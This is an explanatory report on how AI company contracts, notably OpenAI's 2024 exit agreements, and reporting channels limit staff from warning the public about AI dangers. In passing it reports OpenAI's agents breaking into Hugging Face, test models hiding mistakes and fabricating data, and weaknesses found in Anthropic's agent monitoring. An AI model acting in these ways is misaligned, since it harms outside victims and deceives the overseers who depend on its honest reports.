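# Employee speech restrictions and the flow of AI danger evidence to the public

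## What AI company staff know and how it could reach the public

Employee speech restrictions are contract terms, company rules and threats of punishment that limit what current and former employees may say about their employer. Most industries use them, chiefly to protect trade secrets. They matter more at the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Staff there train and test each new model before anyone else can use it, so they are often the first to see signs that it is dangerous. If they cannot speak, the public may learn of the danger late or not at all.

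An insider here is a current or former employee or contractor of a company that develops advanced AI. Insider evidence means nonpublic facts about AI danger that an insider knows from work. It does not include the insider's opinion about how large the risk is, although insiders usually share both.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, lists what AI developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the data used in training, the safety problems that came up during development, and how models performed on internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Outside scientists cannot build their own copies to study, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 major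 developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

### What insiders may know

Companies test their models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers or helping to plan a biological attack, and the results stay internal until the company decides to publish them. In 2026 Anthropic found a large jump in hacking ability in Mythos, a model it had not yet released. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that the company reported the jump itself before release. If it had not, nobody outside the company could have repeated the tests, because they had no access to the model.

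Staff also work with models long before customers do. Anthropic says Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and a model's behaviour in those months can reveal things that no test was designed to find. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of such behaviour from its testing. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported them along with a new internal process for raising safety problems. According to *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026), the models hid mistakes and made up data.

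Staff may also know about incidents with victims outside the company. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Staff can report such an incident only after someone at the company has noticed it, and at first neither company knew about the break-in, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026).

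Staff may also know when a company fails to keep its public safety commitments. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, described a case to a US Senate subcommittee in the *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously, but according to Saunders, there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is a gap between a public claim and internal practice, though not quite a breach of a written promise. A clearer breach would be releasing a model without the checks that the company's own safety policy requires. Bommasani and colleagues give this example and say that it may break no law.

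The last kind of knowledge is what colleagues privately think the odds of disaster are. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (systems far more capable than people). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported both remarks. Staff normally share such estimates in offices and private chats. Although the estimate is an opinion, it is a fact that the person responsible for the work holds it, and the range of estimates across a whole research team would also be a fact if anyone published it.

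### Facts, opinions and the contracts that cover them

Saunders's testimony mixes fact and opinion. His claim about security holes is factual, because someone with OpenAI's access records could confirm or refute it. His view that AI able to do most human jobs was plausible within three years is a forecast. His belief that there was a real risk of OpenAI missing dangerous capabilities in later models is a judgement about his former colleagues. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is somewhere between fact and opinion, since colleagues could dispute it but no single document would settle it.

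A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing a company's confidential information, which includes most insider evidence. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with public facts or personal opinion. An engineer who has signed only an NDA may tell a newspaper that the company is reckless, but may not hand over the test results that led the engineer to think so. An engineer who has also signed a non-disparagement clause may do neither. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 current and former staff of AI companies signed in June 2024, covers criticism in its first principle and confidential information in its fourth, where it accepts that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily.

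Many whistleblower protections cover reports of lawbreaking, but much of what worries insiders is lawful. These protections can therefore exclude both well-founded facts about an unregulated danger and opinions about it. Listeners can ask for proof of a fact, but to rely on an opinion they have to trust the competence and honesty of the person who holds it.

The contracts have force because staff can lose money. AI companies pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, in stages. Taking back or cancelling equity that has already vested is called a clawback. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and declined to sign a non-disparagement agreement, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that documents AI whistleblowing. Jacob Coxon resigned from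 Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He gave up pay he had not yet earned, so no clawback was involved.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Headlines use the word more loosely. Kanchwala's headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, though Coxon mostly published a judgement of how two companies behave. Retaliation is dismissal, loss of pay or other punishment because of a report. Most of the difficulty is in proving that the report was the cause, since an employer can nearly always offer another reason.

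Fear of retaliation has some basis. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers across several industries. Over 90% were insiders, only 13% reported anonymously, and whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43–57% of cases. The sample leaves out people whose reports never became notable, including those who got the problem fixed by talking privately to a manager. The figures therefore describe the kind of case a nervous employee is likely to have heard of, but probably not the typical one.

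### Five steps from seeing a danger to changing minds

For insider evidence to make a difference outside the company, five things have to happen:

1. Someone sees a danger and recognises it as one.
2. That person is free to say so, which depends on contracts, on the law and on what the person can afford to lose.
3. The person finds a recipient who will listen and can act, such as a manager, a board member, a regulator or a journalist.
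4. Somebody other than the insider checks the claim.
5. The claim changes what scientists or the public believe.

The order can vary, and an insider who goes straight to social media may reach the fifth step without completing the fourth. But evidence can get stuck at any step, and fixing the problem at one doesn't fix the problems at the others.

Months before OpenAI's agents got loose in the summer of 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives to warn them about security. As Business Standard (2026) reported it, they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees had seen the danger, and nothing stopped them from describing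 it to their superiors. The warning failed at the third step, because the recipients had the power to act and did not use it. It became public only at the end of September, after the damage was done. A ban on gag clauses would not have changed the executives' answer, but the freedom to go to somebody else might have affected what followed. The whistleblowers in the 30 case studies tended to turn to more independent, outside recipients over time.

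Outsiders usually need the company's help to check a claim. METR is a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests companies' models or investigates their incidents). Charnock and colleagues describe how METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. An outsider without Rein's access could have suspected such weaknesses but could hardly have shown they existed.

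### Scientific agreement and public opinion

The fifth step has two parts, because scientists and the public change their minds in different ways. Scientists come to agree on a claim when people with no stake in it can examine the evidence and, ideally, reproduce it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI developers and those who need evidence from them, including the model, the training data, internal documentation, the logs of what a system did in use, and the computing power to analyse it all. Access to the model and the data, the focus of most of the debate, is not enough to establish how a system behaves. If an insider says that a model deceived its testers last March, other scientists have a reason to investigate, but they still need the logs to check the claim.

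Tobacco firms' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they spent decades telling the public that the question was open. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues draw from both histories the lesson that AI developers should disclose more and let others verify it. Medical researchers could, however, study smokers, and climate scientists could study the atmosphere, without asking anyone's permission. They reached the right answer on their own, so the companies' secrecy and publicity mainly delayed the response of the public and lawmakers. The AI case is harder because outsiders cannot study a model that exists only on a company's servers, and secrecy can therefore delay the science as well.

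Testimony can reach the public very quickly, and it may be enough on its own to change public opinion. Coxon's posts accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Two of his colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. The article quotes warnings and predictions from the posts, but no test results that a reader could check.

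It is much less clear whether the posts changed many minds. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's announcement, found that 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The rise is within the poll's 3-point margin of error, and news of the escaped OpenAI agents was circulating in the same weeks, so even a real shift would not be due to Coxon alone. Ten days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Many people may have been worried before any insider spoke up.

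### Why the timing matters

Many people hope that AI will first go wrong visibly and on a small scale, and that people will notice and governments and companies will correct course before anything irreversible happens. They are assuming that signs of danger will get from the people who see them to the people who can respond, and in time.

Strong statistical evidence against smoking appeared in the 1950s, but the first US warning label did not come until 1966, and the large legal settlement with the states not until 1998. AI leaves less room for such delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve markedly from month to month while major laws take years. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on thin evidence may do harm, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. That choice is harder than it needs to be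 for as long as relevant test results stay inside a company. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests whistleblowing as one possible answer, because trade secrecy and copyright law can block more orderly kinds of disclosure.

Not everything should be made public, because a full account of a company's safeguards could help a thief, a rival or a misbehaving model get past them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted evaluators. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developers write those summaries themselves, and their staff are the most likely to know if one leaves out something important.

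## What staff sign: OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Whether staff can point out such an omission depends first on what they have signed. AI companies rarely publish these contracts, but OpenAI's became public in May 2024. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed on 17 May that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Five days later Vox, the news site Piper wrote for, published the key papers from hundreds of pages it had obtained. No other AI company's terms are known in such detail, so OpenAI's are the best available example for learning to read this kind of contract.

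### Contracts that refer to one another

Someone leaving OpenAI that spring had to deal with several contracts at once. Staff signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined and a grant agreement when they received equity, which came as "units", or shares in OpenAI's future profits. A holding company called Aestas held the units under its own rules, set out in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). When staff left, they received exit papers from OpenAI (2024), which consisted of a short letter and a "General Release" of 25 numbered clauses, two of them blank.

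The harshest term is clear only when the exit letter and the Aestas agreement are read together. In the letter, OpenAI declares the employee a "Withdrawn Member", which looks like bookkeeping but starts a 60-day deadline under the Aestas agreement. A withdrawn member who does not sign a general release in that time loses all units, including vested ones, and must return any money paid out on them since leaving. It is worth looking up any capitalised phrase in such a contract, because its definition may be in a different document.

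### The promise not to criticise

In clause 14 of the release, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party. Companies can already sue over defamation and libel, which are false statements that damage a reputation. "Disparaging" and "derogatory" matter more because they also cover true statements and honest opinions. The promise has no end date. It also applies to statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, affiliates and equity holders, so criticism of an investor could count as a breach.

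The promise is limited to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Most people would understand the clause as Piper summarizes it, as a lifelong ban on criticism. A lawyer could still argue that a dry technical paper about a flaw in a model is not calculated to harm anyone, but whoever wrote the paper would learn whether that argument worked only after publishing it. In the same clause, the employee promises not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with prospective employees and investors, which might rule out advising a friend not to take a job there.

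The ban had exceptions that let employees give information to any state or federal agency, obey a court order, or act together with colleagues over working conditions, as US labour law allows. But they gave up any money they might win through a government case, a term that insiders challenged in a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission. On paper, an employee with evidence of danger could take it to the government, but journalists, outside scientists and the general public counted as third parties under the ban.

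In Clause 6, the release itself, the employee gives up the right to sue over anything that happened before signing. The long list of waived claims includes whistleblowing and retaliation. If OpenAI had punished an employee for a safety report, and the employee then signed to keep vested units, the employee would also have given up the right to sue over that punishment, as far as the law allows.

### The promise not to mention the promise

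Clause 10 requires the employee to keep the terms "completely confidential" permanently. The employee may share them with a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but is liable if any of them discloses the terms. According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. The clause covers the terms and the sum of money but does not expressly mention the agreement's existence. This makes little difference in practice, because a former employee can hardly explain why they cannot comment without disclosing a term.

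Secrecy deters people even if the company never sues anyone. Colleagues cannot share their experiences, so nobody learns whether someone who left earlier refused to sign and kept their equity. Secrecy also misleads outsiders. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, left in May 2024, he at first announced only "I resigned", and several days of speculation followed. Many others had left with a polite message or none, and readers could not tell whether they were content or bound by a contract.

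### Sixty days to sign, or seven

The exit letter gave the employee 60 days to sign a release, but the release OpenAI enclosed became void after seven. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative said the seven-day deadline stood. Another asked for two more weeks. The representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Vox reviewed both exchanges and found that most former employees gave in.

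Departing employees who doubt that the terms are lawful have to decide whether to sign within seven days, before any court could get involved. That is very little time to find an employment lawyer, let alone one who understands profit-sharing units in a holding company.

Signing did not make the equity safe either. Under clause 11, if OpenAI establishes a breach, it can recover any payment made under the agreement, including equity, along with its legal fees. Employees who refused to sign put their units at risk within 60 days, but those who signed could still lose them whenever they said something critical. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested units and sees a one-in-twenty chance that OpenAI would take them over a critical interview. The interview then has an expected cost of $100,000, and the employee gains nothing financially from giving it. Most people would turn it down,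 so the clause would deter criticism without OpenAI having to enforce it.

### Power over the equity itself

Some of OpenAI's powers did not depend on the release. Under the Aestas agreement, OpenAI could remove a member if it decided in good faith that keeping that person would be "materially adverse" to its interests, or if it had "Cause". It could then cut the person's units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Vox described this as a power over anyone the company dismissed, but the agreement required one of those two grounds and could also reach someone who had resigned. A company might well decide that keeping a prominent critic as a member was materially adverse to its interests.

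OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for "Fair Market Value". Staff had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when they received them, and some asked whether the company could therefore buy them back for nothing. OpenAI answered that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

Control over sales was probably the most useful power, because OpenAI could use it without taking anything away. OpenAI was private, so staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange, and they needed its consent to sell to anyone else. The first page of the Aestas agreement carries a warning that the company may never make a profit, so for most holders the only realistic way to turn units into money was a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises for people who hold its equity. Under the agreement, the company's manager decides who may take part, how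 many units they may sell and at what price.

One former employee refused the first release and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers in which it no longer threatened to cancel the units but warned that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". OpenAI could have carried out that threat and still said truthfully that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

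Asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. The statement does not address people who refuse to sign, or how much each person may sell. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

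### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

According to Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. He wanted to be free to say so and refused to sign the release.

The refusal became widely known when simeon_c, a user of the web forum LessWrong, started a discussion there suggesting that donors repay some of what Kokotajlo had lost. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that he was "still not completely free to speak", because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied. Refusing the release preserved his right to criticise OpenAI but gave him no right to reveal what he had seen there.

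Published figures for the equity range from about $1.7 million, which The New York Times reported in June 2024, to the "nearly $2 million" in AIWI's case study. These figures are compatible because units in a private company have no daily market price, so any estimate depends on which tender offer or valuation one uses. The $1.7 million may also have been rounded up. If $1.7 million was 85% of the family's wealth, the total was about $2 million. The sums also fit Business Insider's figures for OpenAI's pay, which were $300,000 in base salary plus about $500,000 a year in units. Two years of such awards would come to $1 million at their grant-date value, and the company's valuation had been rising fast.

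Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, though he could not have known he would when he refused to sign. Piper's first report described the equity as surrendered, while OpenAI insisted that it had never cancelled anyone's. Both accounts can be true, because Kokotajlo had accepted the loss but OpenAI abandoned the policy on 23 May, before his sixty-day deadline. Counted from any date in April, that deadline fell on 31 May at the earliest.

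### What the executives knew

OpenAI first responded after Piper's report of 17 May appeared. A spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

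On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He repeated that the company had never clawed back vested equity, and acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that later leaked, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

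The documents Vox published on 22 May made these accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and his name appears three times on the signature page. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed an exit letter that plainly threatened that anyone with vested units would lose them unless they signed a release within 60 days. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release for the company.

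Altman's signature is weaker evidence of knowledge than Kwon's and Yoon's. The cancellation rule is on page 51 of the Aestas agreement, in dense legal prose. Altman might have signed it without reading that far, so his claim not to have known is possible, though it would mean he did not know the terms on which his staff held most of their pay. It is much harder to believe that Kwon and Yoon did not know, because the sentence is in a short letter they signed. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted the documents.

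Some former employees did not believe Altman. In April 2025 twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an accompanying declaration, reported by Fortune (2025), former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov wrote that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge and involvement. Markov was on the staff during the affair, which gives the statement some weight. But by 2025 Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and the declaration is Markov's judgement of what Altman knew, not documentary evidence of it.

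OpenAI is said never to have clawed back equity, and nobody has publicly produced a case in which it did. But the threat worked without being carried out. According to Vox, former employees had received explicit warnings about their equity, and most of them signed the exit agreements.

### Can equity already earned pay for silence?

A promise is normally enforceable as a contract only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Something a person already has a right to does not usually count, so an employer cannot hold back last month's wages and then offer them as payment for a new promise.

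In most exit agreements, the company offers severance pay that the employee would not otherwise get. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, has said that he turned down close to $1 million in equity that the company offered him for signing. That equity would have been a real payment because it had not yet vested. In the General Release, however, the only specific thing the employee gets is to "retain all equity Units, if any, vested" by the last day of work.

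OpenAI could reply that staff never owned the units outright, because the grant agreements they accepted already required them to sign a release when they left. On this view, the company gave something up by letting them keep the units. The argument is serious and might well justify asking for an ordinary release of legal claims.

It works less well for a promise of silence. *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, written by someone who had not seen the contracts, argued that contract law does not generally permit surprises and that a lifelong non-disparagement clause is not a standard part of a general release. The Aestas agreement mostly supports this. It requires "a general release of claims", which means giving up lawsuits, and its section on releases does not mention criticism.

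The same section does require that the release be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI could argue that this allowed it to add other terms. A court would probably not read those words as letting the company add whatever terms it liked, because OpenAI could then have demanded a year of unpaid work in exchange for pay that staff had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

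No court has publicly ruled on the question, and the release made a ruling unlikely because clause 20 sends disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco. Each side pays half the cost of arbitration, and the loser normally pays the winner's lawyers as well. A former employee who wanted to challenge the non-disparagement clause would have had to risk those fees on top of their equity, and nobody else might have learned of a win. If an arbitrator did strike out the clause, the rest of the agreement, including the confidentiality terms, would survive under clause 18.

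### What OpenAI released and what it kept

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contracts at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

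CNBC reported that the release did not apply where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Employees who can negotiate such a promise tend to be senior. Piper later wrote that Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who left that month, had a mutual agreement. The exception may therefore cover few people, but they include some of those who knew the most.

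Everyone remained bound by confidentiality duties, which matter most for insider evidence. Clause 12 of the release defines "proprietary information" to include OpenAI's policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and "philosophies". That definition covers both the result of a dangerous-capability test and the fact that a team skipped the test. After 23 May, former employees, like anyone who has signed only an NDA, therefore could not disclose such information unless a law protected the disclosure.

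Beth Barnes, who signed the release when leaving OpenAI and later founded METR, thought confidentiality had always been the larger obstacle. Barnes also pointed to the informal power of AI companies, which can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's former colleagues. This is one person's experience, but Barnes was well placed to judge because METR depends on companies for access to their models.

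The form of the release raised doubts too. Clause 19 requires changes to the agreement to be made in "a writing signed by the Parties", but OpenAI sent the release by e-mail. The lack of signatures may not matter much, because a company can usually give up its own rights without the other side's signature, and anyone who spoke out in reliance on the e-mail would have a good defence. But some former employees received a weaker message, which said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change.

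Outsiders also had trouble checking how many people OpenAI had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few had publicly confirmed it. One reason was the secrecy clause. OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the promise not to criticise the company but not from the promise of secrecy, and he asked for permission before mentioning either. Better evidence comes from Piper, who had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release. All of them later said that OpenAI had released them, and the company could hardly have singled them out for release. People who had left before 2019 did not reliably get the e-mail but could get a release by asking.

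OpenAI did not promise in May 2024 to let its critics take part in tender offers. Such sales have since grown very large. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at US$14 billion. Others are still waiting to cash out. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) of "stressing about what's going to happen" to vested equity that made up a "huge proportion" of Ho's net worth. Ho did not report any threat, but a person in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if no contract requires it. OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, and its current rules on staff equity do not appear to be public.

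### Terms at other AI companies

Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, after public allegations that it had asked at least one employee to sign a secret non-disparagement clause, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had never tied such clauses to vested equity, but had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had begun removing them that June. McCandlish added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

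A clause of this kind is probably legally stronger than OpenAI's was, because severance is money the employee has not already earned. It also puts less pressure on the employee, who loses only the severance by refusing. Coxon's public attack on Anthropic in September 2026 is consistent with McCandlish's promise. But Coxon resigned, and people who resign do not usually get severance, so the case is little evidence about those who do. Anthropic's current exit papers do not appear to be public.

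Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. She published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta relied on the clause in her 2017 severance agreement, and within days an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. The order did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The case shows that a large technology company will sometimes use such a clause years after an employee has left, despite the publicity. However, the book was not mainly about AI, and the agreement is too old to show what Meta's AI researchers sign today.

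No exit agreement comparable to OpenAI's appears to be public for Google DeepMind or xAI. This is weak evidence that they have none, because anyone who had signed a clause like OpenAI's clause 10 would not be allowed to mention it, and OpenAI's provision on cancelling equity stayed out of the news for about five years.

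## Whom to tell: the Right to Warn letter and company reporting channels

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI gave up its ban on criticism but kept its confidentiality rules. On 4 June, 13 current and former staff of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about whom insiders should be able to warn of a danger and how much they should be able to reveal.

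Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The six anonymous signatories all came from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The signatories write that some of them feared retaliation, though some of those who stayed anonymous may simply have disliked publicity. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to today's AI systems, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook.

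The signatories argue that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell anyone else. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they say, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But employees' contracts let them raise concerns only with the company, which may be ignoring the problem. Whistleblower law helped little because it mostly covered illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

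California's SB 53 has changed part of this by protecting some staff who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. But *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) still cited the signatories' complaint in arguing for a federal law.

### The four principles

The signatories ask AI companies to make four commitments:

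1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by hindering "any vested economic benefit".
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those three, as long as they protect trade secrets.
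4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already mostly conceded the first principle. But the principle's broad wording about economic benefits would also stop a company from shutting critics out of share sales, which OpenAI had not ruled out. The word "verifiably" in the second principle sets a high standard, because staff would have to be able to check that nobody could trace a report to them. With most hotlines, they have to trust the company on this.

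Under the fourth principle, staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should try it first. Where there is no such process, the signatories think staff should stay free to go straight to the public. They do not define "adequate" or explain how anyone would know that a process had failed.

### From the manager to the public

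The Right to Warn letter proposes that employees raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation before going public. Companies prefer staff to go first to a manager or an internal hotline.

A manager can sometimes fix a problem the same day, without anyone revealing a secret. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) recommends ordinary discussion at work for most safety concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. This is sensible advice for someone who has found a faulty test, but much less useful to someone who objects to a decision made by the manager's superiors, like the two OpenAI employees whose security warnings executives turned down before the 2026 break-in.

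Reporting internally is also risky. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures showing that insiders had reported internally first in 75% of successful cases and in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same group, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the true ratio could be quite different. Some gap is expected because an employer cannot retaliate for a report it never hears about.

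An anonymous hotline is meant to reduce that risk. OpenAI has had one since April 2024, and its compliance team can use it to reply to people without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify them. The hotline protects an employee less when only four people saw the test result being reported.

A bigger weakness is how OpenAI handles safety concerns. When an employee reports misconduct, an investigator collects documents and interviews people, but for a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can end the review there, and OpenAI specifies that this is not a formal investigation. An employee who believes that well-informed executives made a reckless choice may therefore be told only that the right people had enough information.

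A board can overrule those executives, delay a release or order an outside inquiry. Directors depend heavily on what management tells them, so hearing directly from a researcher could be very valuable. But OpenAI's compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no direct route to the committee for staff who disagree with the outcome. The committee was a week old when the Right to Warn letter appeared, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member; he left the committee that September. Management can also prevail over a board. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to quit.

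Regulators, unlike journalists, can demand documents and impose penalties. OpenAI promises that staff may go to any government body without telling the company first, and it points them to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. The usefulness of a report depends largely on whether the agency has power over the matter and understands it. The federal agencies OpenAI names deal with job discrimination, labour relations and securities, and none was set up to judge whether a model can deceive its testers. Officials may also keep a report confidential, which protects the insider but prevents other scientists from learning from it.

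An independent organisation such as the evaluator METR has technical skill that most agencies lack, but it cannot force a company to hand anything over. OpenAI's list of outside authorities contains only government bodies, so the company's promise about external reports does not cover reports to METR. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, addressed this problem in a letter to the company's oversight bodies. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three replied that they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations.

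AIWI's Third Opinion service partly gets around this by letting insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts can say whether a concern makes technical sense, but not whether the insider has the facts right.

Going public can succeed where the other routes fail, because executives care about customers, recruits and lawmakers. OpenAI abandoned its threat to cancel equity six days after a journalist exposed it. But publication is the only step that nobody can undo, and the public cannot order a company to do anything. The public also often has little evidence to judge by. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. That many people are unlikely to have invented the same fear, but readers cannot question them or see what they saw.

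### The case for publishing confidential information

OpenAI rejects the fourth principle except where the law requires otherwise. When it published its revised policy in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it "continues to distinguish between raising concerns and revealing company trade secrets". Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer cannot legally punish someone for making.

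The main argument for the principle is that the facts worth having are usually confidential. Under the third principle alone, insiders could tell the public their opinion of a model but often not the test results behind it.

A right to publish as a last resort should also make the earlier reporting channels work better. Directors who know that a researcher may publish a report in three months have a reason to respond to it, whereas they lose nothing by ignoring one that must stay inside the company. In most cases, their response would leave the researcher with nothing to publish.

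Supporters also doubt that companies will disclose their own bad news. In their opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Koch helps run AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, but the order of events is easy to check. An employee who publicly reported such an incident in its first week would have revealed little that a competitor could use.

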